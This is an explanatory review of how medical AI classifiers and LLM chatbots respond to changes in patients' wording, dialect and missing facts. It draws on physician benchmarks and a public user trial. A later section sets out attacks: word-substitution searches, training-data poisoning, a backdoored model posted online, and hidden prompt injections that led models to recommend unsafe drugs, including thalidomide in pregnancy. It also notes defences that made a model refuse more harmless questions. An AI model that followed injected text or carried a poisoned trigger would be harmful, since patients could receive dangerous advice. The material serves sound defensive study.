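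Mutual information is a poor way to compare students with models, however, because it is always low for a reader who nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and the students in 40%, and neither ever changes an answer. Both are perfectly consistent, but the students would score 0.67 and the model 0.10. The real models almost never recommended managing at home, so this effect must explain at least part of their low score.

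Another experiment in *The MedPerturb Dataset* used GPT-4 to act out a conversation between doctor and patient for each of 100 cases and then summarise what the patient had said. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than students who read the original case descriptions, and recommended tests and other resources 20% less often. The models' advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down something important, or LLMs may be better than people at reading text written by LLMs. Either way, a clinician who reads a chatbot's summary instead of the patient's own message may give different advice.

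### Models against physicians

In September 2026, the MIT group published a much larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Instead of students, it used ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, and it measured accuracy rather than mutual information. The benchmark contains 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, drawn from Reddit posts, messages from fictional cancer patients, exam questions and short clinical scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions. Before changing patients' gender, the researchers left out cases that mentioned pregnancy, prostate cancer or other sex-specific matters.

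Every version of a case came with the same questions about home care, visits and resources. The physicians supplied 7,356 readings, three for each version they covered, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. For each question, the majority answer of three physicians on the original counted as correct. Five LLMs produced more than 226,000 responses. The physicians and the models all answered the same yes-or-no questions, which matters because the answer format can affect a triage score.

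Tone was changed only in the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages, because only these contain a patient's own words. The changes were milder than in the earlier studies. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?"

| Reader | Original cases, all sources | Reddit posts, original | Reddit posts, colourful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 88.1% | 83.1% |
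| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 85.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 69.5% | 64.2% |

On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%. A program that always gave the more common answer would be right about 84–85% of the time, which makes both scores less impressive. Two of the models scored below this baseline.

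GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the tone was colourful. This drop can't simply be subtracted from 91.7%, because the tone changes cover only two of the sources, and the physicians' accuracy also fell by about five points on the altered cases. Part of the physicians' drop is probably an artefact, because each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answer for the original cases but not for the altered ones.

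Llama and MedGemma each lost 5.3 points on the Reddit posts, hardly more than the physicians. The results therefore clearly support the claim that models are more sensitive to tone than physicians only for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek. In 2025 Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on all three studies, told MIT News that LLMs "are fragile to changes that human clinicians are not". That now looks a little too strong, because tone seems to affect physicians too.

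Changes of gender had less effect on the physicians, who lost at most 2.4 points on any question. Across the three questions, Llama lost an average of 2.2 points, MedGemma 3.3, GPT-4o 3.4, Qwen 10.4 and DeepSeek 15.0.

There was little sign that the models consistently did worse for women. The clearest sign came from MedGemma, whose advice about visits was 8.5 points less accurate for female patients than for male ones. But after the rewrite swapped the patients' genders, MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases originally about women. If the model had been reacting to gender, the gap should have reversed. More likely, those cases were harder for it for some other reason.

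DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 82.8% on the original cases to between 59.0% and 61.8% after each of the four changes. The similar drops are surprising, because swapping "he" for "she" has little in common with adding "really" or "maybe". Perhaps they came from something that all the altered versions shared, such as having been through GPT-4o. The researchers could have tested this with a neutral GPT-4o paraphrase, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

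### Whether the rewrite changed the case

One objection to all of these experiments is that a model that changes its advice may be responding to a real medical difference. A patient who says their arms "really" hurt may be in more pain than one who says only that their arms hurt.

To deal with this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for the original and the altered version. They filtered the cases separately for each question, which removed between 9% and 27% of them, and recalculated the accuracy on the originals for the cases that remained. If a rewrite had changed what the patient needed, the physicians' advice should have changed too. In the remaining cases it didn't, so a model that changed its answer was probably reacting to something the physicians considered irrelevant.

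All five models still lost accuracy. These are the average changes over the four kinds of rewrite, in percentage points:

| Reader | Average | Home care | Visit | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek | −14.2 | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |

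(The paper's summary gives DeepSeek's loss on visits as 12.5 points, but its detailed results work out at 22.5, which also fits the stated average.)

The objection explains part of the original result. When only the tone was made colourful, GPT-4o lost about 5.4 points on these cases, compared with 10.1 on the full set. Close to half of the loss therefore came from cases in which the physicians had also changed their minds.

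This table is useful mainly for showing how much accuracy the models lost. The physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen much, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority stayed the same.

Gourabathina and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, because two descriptions can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent. A physician might recommend a visit in both cases, but today for one patient and next week for the other. In one of the researchers' examples, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and "difficulty swallowing", which the uncertain version changed to "some difficulty swallowing". The change makes the symptom sound milder, so the two messages aren't quite the same. The physicians wanted to see the patient either way, but four of the five models no longer recommended a visit or any tests after the change.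 That is a serious error whether or not "some" means milder symptoms.

In another example, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch, and the uncertain version made the patient sound less sure that lunch was the cause. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version. None of the five models recommended tests for the original, but all five did for the uncertain version.

The same change of tone can lead to too little care for one patient and too much for another. The 2025 study of typos and tone found a shift towards less care. In the 2026 benchmark, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the patient's description often increased the rate further. The two studies used different models and mostly different cases, so neither result reliably predicts which way another model will err.

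### Vague stories, missing facts and firm opinions

Real messages often contain more than symptoms. Apartsin and Aperstein found that long digressions make classifiers less accurate, but a single remark can also mislead a model if it suggests an explanation. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* discusses earlier work which found that misleading background in a patient's history could bias ChatGPT's diagnosis. If the text mentions that the patient is "anxious about her symptoms", for example, the model may lean towards a psychological cause.

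Opinions about the diagnosis can have a similar effect. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and other models on medical questions, some of which included someone else's opinion or left out part of the case. GPT-4o was fairly stable when information was missing, but it was highly susceptible to assertively worded outside opinions, which lowered its accuracy. A patient who writes "my sister is a nurse and says it's definitely a migraine" may therefore get a worse answer than one who doesn't mention the sister.

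For GPT-4o, the researchers recommend hedging opinions about the diagnosis. The MIT benchmark tested hedged symptoms instead, and GPT-4o scored about eight points lower on the Reddit posts when rewrites gave the symptoms an uncertain tone by adding "maybe" and "I think". Together, the results suggest that patients should state their symptoms plainly and avoid presenting a guess about the cause as a fact.

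*How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that every model tested was less accurate when essential information was missing. Accuracy fell most without physical examination findings or the results of laboratory and other tests. Leaving out the patient's history had the next largest effect, and leaving out details such as age and sex usually mattered less. Patients at home seldom have examination findings or test results to type in, so a model's score on exam questions that include them will tend to overstate how well it does with a patient's message.

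### Other kinds of English

A patient who doesn't write in standard English may get a less accurate diagnosis for reasons unrelated to tone. If a word-counting classifier trained on standard English has few of the patient's words on its list, nearly every count is zero, and the diagnosis depends mostly on the constants that the classifier adds to each score. A large language model's training data probably includes some text in most widely spoken languages, but much less in some than in others.

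Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tested the effect of wording with Nigerian Pidgin, which about 120 million people speak. They wrote 20 cases in standard English, in Pidgin and in English influenced by Yoruba, another Nigerian language. They then asked two models to label each case as COVID-19, another kind of pneumonia, or normal. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which is general-purpose, and N-ATLAS, an open model built for Nigerian languages and Nigerian-accented English.

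| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | N-ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80% | 85% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 65% | 55% |
| Yoruba-influenced English | 60% | 75% |

With only 20 cases, each one counts for five percentage points. Llama got three fewer cases right in Pidgin than in standard English, which could easily be chance. N-ATLAS got six fewer right, and in half of the Pidgin cases it gave a different diagnosis than it had in standard English. This is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the researchers had set both models to remove random variation from their answers.

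Surprisingly, the model built for Nigeria did worse on Pidgin. Gabriel and Yusuf suspect that its training data contained mostly formal Pidgin, such as the BBC uses, rather than the everyday Pidgin patients speak in clinics. If so, a developer can't assume that a model is safe for a group of patients just because it officially supports their language. A test with a few hundred messages from real patients would be much more convincing than these 20 cases, but even this small result is a reason to run that test before using such a model in a Nigerian clinic.

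### Real people in conversation with a model

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the model would read, and nobody had to act on the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public decide what to tell the model and act on its answer. Their Oxford-led randomised trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults.

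Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

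The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often that of the National Health Service. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

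| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in barely a third. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the LLM users.

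The LLM users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

#### From the patient to the model

The drop from 95% to around 70% happened during the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in just 7 of those. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

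The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer but followed it with wrong ones when the participant added more details. Two others focused on a minor detail in the message, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Some of the drop may also come from how the researchers measured it. When they tested the models alone, they asked directly for relevant conditions, but a participant might ask only what to do. If the model sensibly replied "go to hospital now" without naming a condition, the researchers would have counted that as a failure.

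In one example, two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed on the surface of the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but the messages differed in one important way. Only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. So the model was partly responding to a clinical fact that the other participant had left out, although the scenario mentioned it.

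Even from the shorter description, GPT-4o should have recommended urgent care instead of lying down, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency too. It could also have asked how quickly the headache had started, as a doctor would have. A participant without medical training had no reason to think that the word "suddenly" mattered.

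#### From the model to the patient

More correct answers were lost after the models had suggested them, because participants left them out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

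Choosing between two or three possible diagnoses takes medical knowledge, which the people asking for help lacked. Some relied on how the model sounded, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could tell them.

The trial's scoring also favoured longer lists, because participants needed to name only one correct condition and weren't penalised for wrong ones. They might have scored higher by copying down everything the model suggested. But a list of three possible illnesses doesn't help a patient much if they can't tell which is likely.

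#### Simulated patients and newer models

A developer could look for such problems without recruiting hundreds of people by having a second LLM play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one.

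The simulation also did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult. Simulated patients' scores were only weakly related to real people's scores for the level of care, and unrelated to them for the conditions. This weakens much of the other evidence about wording, because LLMs wrote the changes of tone in all three MIT studies. Exam questions were no better at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. On MedQA questions about the same illnesses, some models scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right.

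The trial is also limited because its participants were healthy people reading about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with a real headache would have more reason to answer carefully and could answer questions the scenario didn't cover, but might also be too frightened or ill to describe the pain well.

The three models are also from 2024, as is GPT-4o in the MIT benchmark, so none of these results shows how current models would do. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether people using them would do any better.

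A model that asks good questions should lose less information at the start. In the SymptomAI study, the chatbots that interviewed the user first did better than the one that let the user lead the conversation. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists of diagnoses, so their result doesn't show whether users would have picked the right diagnosis from the list.

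## How a symptom classifier can be deliberately misled

A misspelled symptom can change a diagnosis by accident, so someone could also misspell it on purpose. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, but that a human reader would judge unchanged. A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which someone could change its output. For a medical chatbot, these include the patient's message, the documents the chatbot looks up, its training data and the model itself.

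Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments. None of the studies and news reports described below documents a real attack on a symptom classifier. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one would look like any other misdiagnosis.

### Who could do it, and why

| Point of attack | Who could reach it | What they might gain | How plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
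| The patient's text | The patient, or malicious software on the patient's device | An earlier appointment, a prescription, a better-paid billing code | High for patients, but lying is usually easier |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can publish a web page or edit a clinic's files | Sales, or influence over treatment | High for web pages, lower for a clinic's own files |
| Training data | Anyone who can post text or datasets online | Influence over every user of the model | Moderate, because it is cheap but hard to aim |
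| The model | An insider, or someone who shares altered copies | Control over its answers on chosen topics | Low on a company's own servers, higher for downloaded models |

The last column is a rough judgement, not a measurement. For example, a patient who wants to be seen sooner has little need for an adversarial example, because they can falsely report "crushing chest pain", which misleads nurses as well as software. Careful rewording is worth the effort only if a person might check the text later and catch a lie.

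Billing is probably the most plausible setting for deliberately misleading a classifier. If a clinic's software assigns billing codes from written notes, a clinician could word a note to trigger a better-paid code without stating anything false, and an insurer would find it hard to challenge. This argument rests only on incentives, and it applies more to clinicians' notes than to patients' messages.

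*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a chatbot that takes a patient's symptoms, searches a database or asks a doctor, and passes on the answer in plain language. A user who wants to embarrass the provider could manipulate the chatbot into giving wrong or offensive advice in the doctor's name, which could damage the provider's reputation or cause legal trouble.

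### Attacks outside the laboratory

The clearest real cases involve marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different manipulative prompts from 31 real businesses in links sent by email. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button opened the reader's chatbot with a prewritten request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. At least one prompt promoted a health service.

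Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between chatbots and over time. The prompts concerned which sources a chatbot recommends, not its diagnoses. But a patient who clicked such a button and a month later asked about a rash might receive the health service's marketing as medical advice.

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard fed fake regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews some prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's direct sign-off. The chatbot then tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment.

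A patient who wanted opioids would have an obvious motive to trick the chatbot, but doing so wouldn't necessarily get them the drug. Doctronic says that its programmes exclude controlled substances whatever the conversation contains, and that a physician reviews prescriptions made elsewhere in the country.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how easily false information can reach chatbots from the open web. She invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots later described the condition as real. Her team didn't have to break into any system, and a company selling a treatment could do the same with less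 obvious signs that the condition was fake.

### Swapping words until the label changes

Most research on deliberately misleading classifiers uses automatic word substitution. The program TextFooler, for example, starts by estimating how much each word matters. It removes the word w from the message x and measures how far the probability of the current diagnosis c falls:

$$I(w) = P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x \setminus w)$$

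In the earlier example with invented scores, removing "silvery" lowers the probability of psoriasis from 84% to 23%, so the word's importance is 61 percentage points. Removing "my" would barely change the probability.

The program starts with the most important word and tries replacing it with words of similar meaning. It finds these in a table that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, with related words close together. It discards any replacement that is a different part of speech or makes the whole sentence too different, according to a computed score. If a replacement changes the diagnosis, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the program keeps the most damaging replacement and moves on to the next word.

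This search doesn't require access to the classifier's internals, but it takes many attempts. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks* that, without that access, most such methods query a model hundreds or thousands of times for each text.

In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025) used TextFooler on first-person descriptions of lung problems. The dataset has 10,000 texts in each of eight categories. They ran 1,000 attacks on each of three classifiers: MedBERT, a version of the language model BERT pretrained on medical text; a random forest, in which many decision trees vote; and a "stack" that combines several simpler classifiers.

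| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success of standard attack | Success of variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBERT | 99.97% | 14.6% | 85.4% | 35.5% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 72.3% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| Stack | 99.98% | 94.6% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

In the variant, the replacement words came from a BERT model instead of the table. MedBERT was the same in both experiments, so the success rate depends heavily on the attack as well as on the classifier. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 76.8% against BERT, which matches neither figure in the detailed results.

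The random forest may also look safer than it is. Its probabilities change in steps as individual trees switch their votes, so removing one word may give the search very little information. A method designed for forests might mislead it more often.

The near-perfect accuracy is also suspicious, and Maulana and colleagues call it unrealistic. Many of the texts contain stray dictionary words such as "anticeremonial" and "sawney", perhaps because a program generated thousands of variants from a smaller number of originals. If so, the test set probably contained near-copies of training texts, as the Symptom2Disease test set may. A classifier trained on real patients' messages could be easier or harder to fool.

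Attacks on clinicians' notes date back to at least 2019, when *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* presented a program that changed the diagnoses that models assigned to notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The program had one version for attackers who can see inside the model and another for those who can't.

Some attacks don't need a search. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023) added the word "breast" three times to the end of cancer pathology reports. This cut the accuracy of a classifier with 25 labels from 96% to 23%. A pathologist would notice the extra words at once and ignore them.

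### Errors that may not be errors

Changing a symptom can change the correct diagnosis, so a "successful" attack doesn't always produce an error. Maulana and colleagues give an example of a successful attack in which the patient coughs up mucus and the correct label is obstructive pulmonary disease. In the altered version, "pus" replaces "mucus", and the classifier switches to a category of infectious diseases. Pus suggests an infection, so a doctor who read only the altered version might agree with the classifier.

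The same attack turned "I feel very tired" into "I smell much weary", which no reader would say means the same thing. Maulana and colleagues used a computed score to measure how similar the altered descriptions were to the originals, and it averaged only 71% for the successful attacks on MedBERT. The share of these successes that a doctor would call misdiagnoses is therefore unknown and could be well below 100%.

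Doctors could help settle this by reading the altered texts, as physicians did when Gourabathina and colleagues tested changes of tone. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, records whether clinicians helped design or assess each test, which would be sensible to check before trusting any success rate.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) alters the answers given to a questionnaire system and screens the altered answers for medical plausibility. The system asks up to eight questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, and then predicts whether a person has a high or low risk of dying within four years. The experiment used answers from a US health survey rather than free text, and predicting the risk of death is not diagnosis in the usual sense.

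Liu assumed that the attacker could see everything inside the model, which an outsider rarely can. The simplest of the six attacks moves every answer a little in whichever direction increases the model's error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J\bigr)$$

Here x is the set of answers, each scaled between −1 and 1, J is the model's error, and ε is the size of the change. Averaged over seven values of ε from 0.1 to 2, the attacks' success rates ranged from 33% for this attack to 65% for the strongest.

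The averages include some very large changes. An ε of 2 spans the full scale, so it could turn any answer into its opposite. With the smallest changes, the strongest attack still succeeded 36.5% of the time. A change of 0.1 equals about three years of age, an error someone could easily make on a form. But many questions, such as whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, allow only yes or no, so a person can't change those answers slightly.

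The plausibility screening used 247 automatic rules on things like blood pressure limits and which conditions occur together. Liu reports a success rate of 97.6%, but this is 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and ε, not a share of patients.

The rules checked whether the answers were consistent with each other, but not whether they still described the same person. In one of Liu's examples, an attack changed a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18, and the rules corrected it to 22.5. The corrected answers describe a person of healthy weight instead of an obese one, and the two may really have different risks of death. The experiment shows that false answers can produce false predictions, as a patient's lies can mislead a doctor.

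Xian and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the patient's description alone. They took multiple-choice medical exam questions and replaced one of the wrong options with another of the same kind, such as a different drug or disease. In one question, where the correct answer was blood pressure, replacing the wrong option "creatine phosphokinase" with "parathyroid hormone" made the model answer wrongly. The patient hadn't changed, so this was a real error. However, patients can't usually edit the list of possible answers, so the method is more useful for testing a model than for attacking one.

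### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can change the training data can mislead a classifier without altering any patient's message. Suppose the word "silvery" appears in 16 training texts, all labelled psoriasis. Relabelling most of them as impetigo could make the classifier treat silvery scales as evidence for impetigo. Even if it then missed all ten psoriasis cases in a correctly labelled test set of 240, its accuracy would fall by only about four percentage points.

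The Symptom2Disease dataset would be easy to poison. Its origin is unknown and versions with different numbers of diseases already circulate, so a developer who downloaded an altered copy would have little reason to suspect it.

Large language models are trained on a great deal of data, but an attacker may have to change only a tiny part of it. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were significantly more likely to give harmful answers. They still did about as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

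For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.001% of the training data is 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. One person could produce that many with an LLM. Getting them past a company's filters and into its training data would be harder, and the attacker couldn't choose which patients would see the results.

Tampering with a finished model gives an attacker more control. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its creators edited the open-source model GPT-J so that certain trigger words produced misinformation, then posted it on Hugging Face to show how people might download such a model without knowing it had been altered. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers faces this risk directly, while patients who use a company's chatbot rely on the company's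 security.

### Hidden instructions

An LLM is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which wouldn't work on a classifier that counts words. The LLM receives the developer's instructions, the patient's message and any retrieved documents as text, and it can mistake part of the message or documents for an instruction. A direct injection is in the patient's message, and an indirect one is in something else the model reads, such as a web page or a medical record.

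*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). In half of them, a program secretly added text to the patient's message. Some of this text used details of the patient's case to promote a treatment, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. The models gave unsafe treatment advice in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94%), compared with 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. In 75 of the manipulated conversations, the models still gave the unsafe advice when the patient asked a follow-up question.

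In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined version of the attack on three of the leading models at the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In 14 of 15 conversations, the model recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The models never did so without the hidden text. This part of the study covered only one scenario, and newer models may resist better.

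The experiment imitates malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension. Code that can rewrite the patient's question could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, so it wouldn't need to fool a model. Hidden text in a document is a more serious concern because the attacker needs no access to the patient's device.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models with 67 direct attacks and 64 attacks in which the material given to the model included a poisoned document, such as a fake guideline update. Without any defence, direct attacks led to severely harmful answers 64–99% of the time, depending on the model. Poisoned documents did so 2–64% of the time. Emergency triage was among the tasks most vulnerable to direct attacks.

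These percentages are probably too high. Another LLM graded the answers, and about 27% of its grades were unusable. Lee, Jang and Choi counted those answers as harmful as a precaution. They also assumed that the system had already retrieved the poisoned document, so the results don't show how often an attacker would get the system to retrieve it.

### Defences and their gaps

*Adversarial training* means adding altered examples to the training data with their original labels, so that the model learns to ignore the changes. Karikari tested it on models that predict diabetes, heart disease and stroke from structured data, and it stopped every attack tested, though other attacks might still work. Free text is more difficult, because a classifier trained to treat "pus" as "mucus" would become harder to fool but worse at recognising infections.

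Developers can also train LLMs to resist hidden instructions. *SecPO* (2026) includes a test of one such model, Meta-SecAlign, in which injected text contained an instruction to produce a plausible but incorrect diagnosis. The model incorrectly diagnosed nonspecific proctitis (inflammation of the rectum). One failure doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that this training can fail on diagnosis as well as on treatment advice.

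Input checks are meant to catch an attack before it reaches the model. Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad removed the names of the cancer types from the pathology reports. Accuracy was then about 95%, and adding "breast" no longer changed it, but the filter covers only the words on its list. Karikari limited extreme values in the patient's data, but this failed completely against an attack that used many small changes to mislead the diabetes model.

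Lee, Jang and Choi tested four defences, including one that used a small LLM to remove suspicious instructions from the user's message and another that did the same for retrieved documents. The table shows how often four of the models still gave a severely harmful answer:

| Model | Direct attack, no defence | Direct attack, message filtered | Poisoned document, no defence | Poisoned document, filtered |
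|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 50.7% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 68.7% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 64.2% | 26.6% | 15.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 89.6% | 53.1% | 42.2% |

No defence brought the success rate of direct attacks below 50.7% on any of the 13 models. Combining the two filters also made Meditron-70B refuse 34% of harmless medical questions, up from 16%, so a patient with a real emergency might get no answer. Lee, Jang and Choi built these defences for research, and a company's own filters may work better.

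Filters that look for commands can miss a false statement that contains none, such as an invented guideline. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes checking whether the clinical judgements in a patient's record fit the patient's findings. Such a check should flag a record that calls chest pain harmless but also lists signs of a heart attack. It would be less useful for a message typed at home, which may contain no findings to check against.

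Limiting the number of queries per user slows word-substitution searches. But Xian and colleagues designed their attack to need few queries, and hidden instructions may need only one message. An attacker can also avoid the limit by searching for substitutions on a copy of the classifier. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which more than 84% of the inputs designed on a copy also fooled the original. Anyone with a laptop could quickly make a close copy of a classifier trained on a public dataset such as Symptom2Disease.

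*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) argues for safety controls around the model instead of relying on the model to recognise injected text. Doctronic's exclusion of controlled substances is one such control because it applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. For triage, a developer could require a nurse to review any message that mentions chest pain before the software advises staying at home. This would prevent some dangerous under-triage, but it wouldn't stop a patient from inventing chest pain to get an earlier appointment.

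## What wrong answers cost patients

An accuracy score counts every wrong diagnosis as one error, but the harm to the patient depends on what people do because of it. Mistaking impetigo for psoriasis usually does little harm, because a doctor will probably notice the mistake at the appointment. If a program mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine, the patient may go to bed instead of going to hospital.

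### How a wrong label leads to harm

The most dangerous consequence of a wrong answer is delayed treatment. For example, diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, can begin with thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea. But it is an emergency, and a patient who waits two days for an appointment may be critically ill by then.

False reassurance delays care for people who would otherwise have sought help. It can do great harm to someone who was about to call an ambulance, but does little to someone who was going to stay at home anyway. The harm a program does therefore depends partly on what its users would have decided without it, which few studies measure.

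Too much caution also harms patients. A needless visit takes time and often money, may lead to tests with their own risks, and makes other patients wait longer. One needless visit does far less harm than a missed haemorrhage, but needless visits can be much more common.

A wrong label can also lead to the wrong treatment, especially one the patient can buy without a prescription. Steroid cream helps psoriasis but can make a fungal infection worse. A clinician who reads "migraine, 70%" before meeting the patient may give that first suggestion too much weight (*anchoring*) and never ask how suddenly the headache began.

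### When a small risk should decide the advice

Suppose a program reads a message about a severe headache and gives migraine a probability of 70%, tension headache 25% and brain haemorrhage 5%. Migraine is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient may still need to go to hospital, because missing a haemorrhage does far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed emergency (a false negative). Both are extra costs compared with the right decision. Sending the patient to emergency care is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)C_FP. Keeping the patient at home has an average cost of pC_FN. Emergency care is the better choice if

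$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If missing a haemorrhage does 99 times as much harm as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, risk of haemorrhage. The patient's risk is 5%, well above that, so they should go to the emergency department, even though migraine is by far the most likely diagnosis.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless referral | Threshold for emergency care |
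|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, as in the top row. Suppose 1,000 patients send this message and 50 of them have a haemorrhage. Advising them all to stay at home is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 haemorrhages, while sending them all to hospital is right 5% of the time and misses none. With the values above, advising everyone to stay at home does about five times as much damage as sending everyone to hospital (4,950 units against 950).

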